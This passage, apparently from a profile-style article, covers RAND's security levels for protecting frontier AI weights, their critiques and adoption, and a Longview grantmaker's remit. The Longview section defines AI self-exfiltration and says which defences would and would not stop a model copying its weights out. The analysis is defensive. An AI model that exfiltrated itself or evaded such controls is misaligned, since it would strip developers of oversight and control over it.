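A list of measures can also encourage box-ticking, where a company implements everything on the SL3 list but overlooks a weakness specific to its own systems. The team acknowledged this risk but said the lists are a starting point for security staff, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They added that looser frameworks let companies define security very differently, which is a problem when the public bears some of the risk. This is a good reply as long as the levels remain a shared vocabulary. It would be weaker if a regulator made the lists compulsory, because companies would then have a reason to do only what the lists require.

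The attacker classes may also become outdated. They describe attackers by staff, time and money, and AI is letting attackers do more with all three. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. An attacker with $10,000 may then be able to do what once took a criminal syndicate, and a company that chose SL2 to guard against attackers with that budget would be underprotected. The team did say its scores described feasibility at the time and might change substantially.

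The report covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage, misuse through a company's public service, or measures that governments could take. SecurityWeek noted in an interview with Nevo and Lahav that the report applies only to private models, since there is no point in protecting weights that anyone can download.

### What others have done with it

The levels have become a common way to talk about AI security. Google DeepMind used them in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework to describe how well it should protect models with dangerous capabilities. That year the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, started a task force named after SL5. The task force aims to protect weights and algorithms from the most capable states, according to the Institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also from the Institute, counts more than 50 participants,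 including decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers.

Nevo has called for a national "sprint" to reach SL5 in the United States. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, he also said that SL5 would be enough to protect a "Manhattan Project" for AI from a country like China with its own AI project. Some of the experts his team had interviewed were less confident, and his claim depends on someone first building a system that did not exist when the report came out.

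RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Nevo and Bradley worked on this second report, but Karpur is not an author. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and define a separate set of five levels for insights. They argue that a stolen technique can in some respects be worth more than a stolen model, because a thief with the necessary computing power and engineers can use it in every later model.

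This is also a reason not to spend everything on protecting the weights. A researcher can give away an insight in a short conversation, and limits on outgoing data won't prevent that. The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the part they need. That is hard on researchers, who often make progress by talking to each other. Companies may therefore choose different security levels for the two, such as SL4 for the weights and SL2 for insights.

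### Longview

At Longview, Karpur leads grantmaking to prevent the theft, sabotage and self-exfiltration of frontier AI systems, which is a broader scope than the weights report had. Self-exfiltration is when an AI system copies its own weights out of its developer's control.

The report's five classes of attacker are all human. A model that tried to escape would be something like an insider, since it already runs on the company's machines. A limit on outgoing data should work just as well against a model as against a spy, but background checks and rules about visitors would be useless against a model. Sabotage needs different defences because a saboteur wants to change the model and may not need to take anything out. The company therefore has to be able to detect tampering with the weights or the training data.

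Longview Philanthropy lists Karpur as one of several programme officers on its AI team, whose grantmaking Michael Aird leads. Longview offers tailored advice to donors who give more than $1 million a year (*Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*). These donors can give directly to the organisations it recommends or contribute to one of its funds.

No particular grant can be publicly traced to Karpur, since when a donor follows Longview's advice and pays an organisation directly, the adviser's name need not appear anywhere. Longview has funded work close to his remit. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for hardware that could help secure model weights, enforce export controls and check that countries keep to agreements on AI. The money was for designs, prototypes and secure enclosures, and for people to try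 to break them. Nothing shows that Karpur judged the proposals, though his work on electronics and weight security would have made him an obvious person to do so.

Longview also runs a private fund for AI work, which supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The listed donor contact is another programme officer, Aidan O'Gara.

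Karpur seems to have said little about AI in public under his own name. Nevo gave 80,000 Hours a long interview about the weights report (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#195*), and he and Lahav spoke to the press. The report is therefore the best guide to Karpur's views on AI security, though an imperfect one, since he was one of six authors.

He also sits on the board of Intelligence Security Laboratories, a non-profit in Washington that builds secure infrastructure for advanced AI. Philanthropists fund it, but it isn't clear whether Longview's donors are among them. The laboratory describes its approach on f4.fund as "closer to avionics or reactor control than enterprise software". Engineers design a reactor's controls to shut it down when something goes wrong, whereas a business usually wants its software to keep running. Similarly, under SL5, staff may not connect an outside device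 to repair a critical system on the isolated network, even if customers have to wait.
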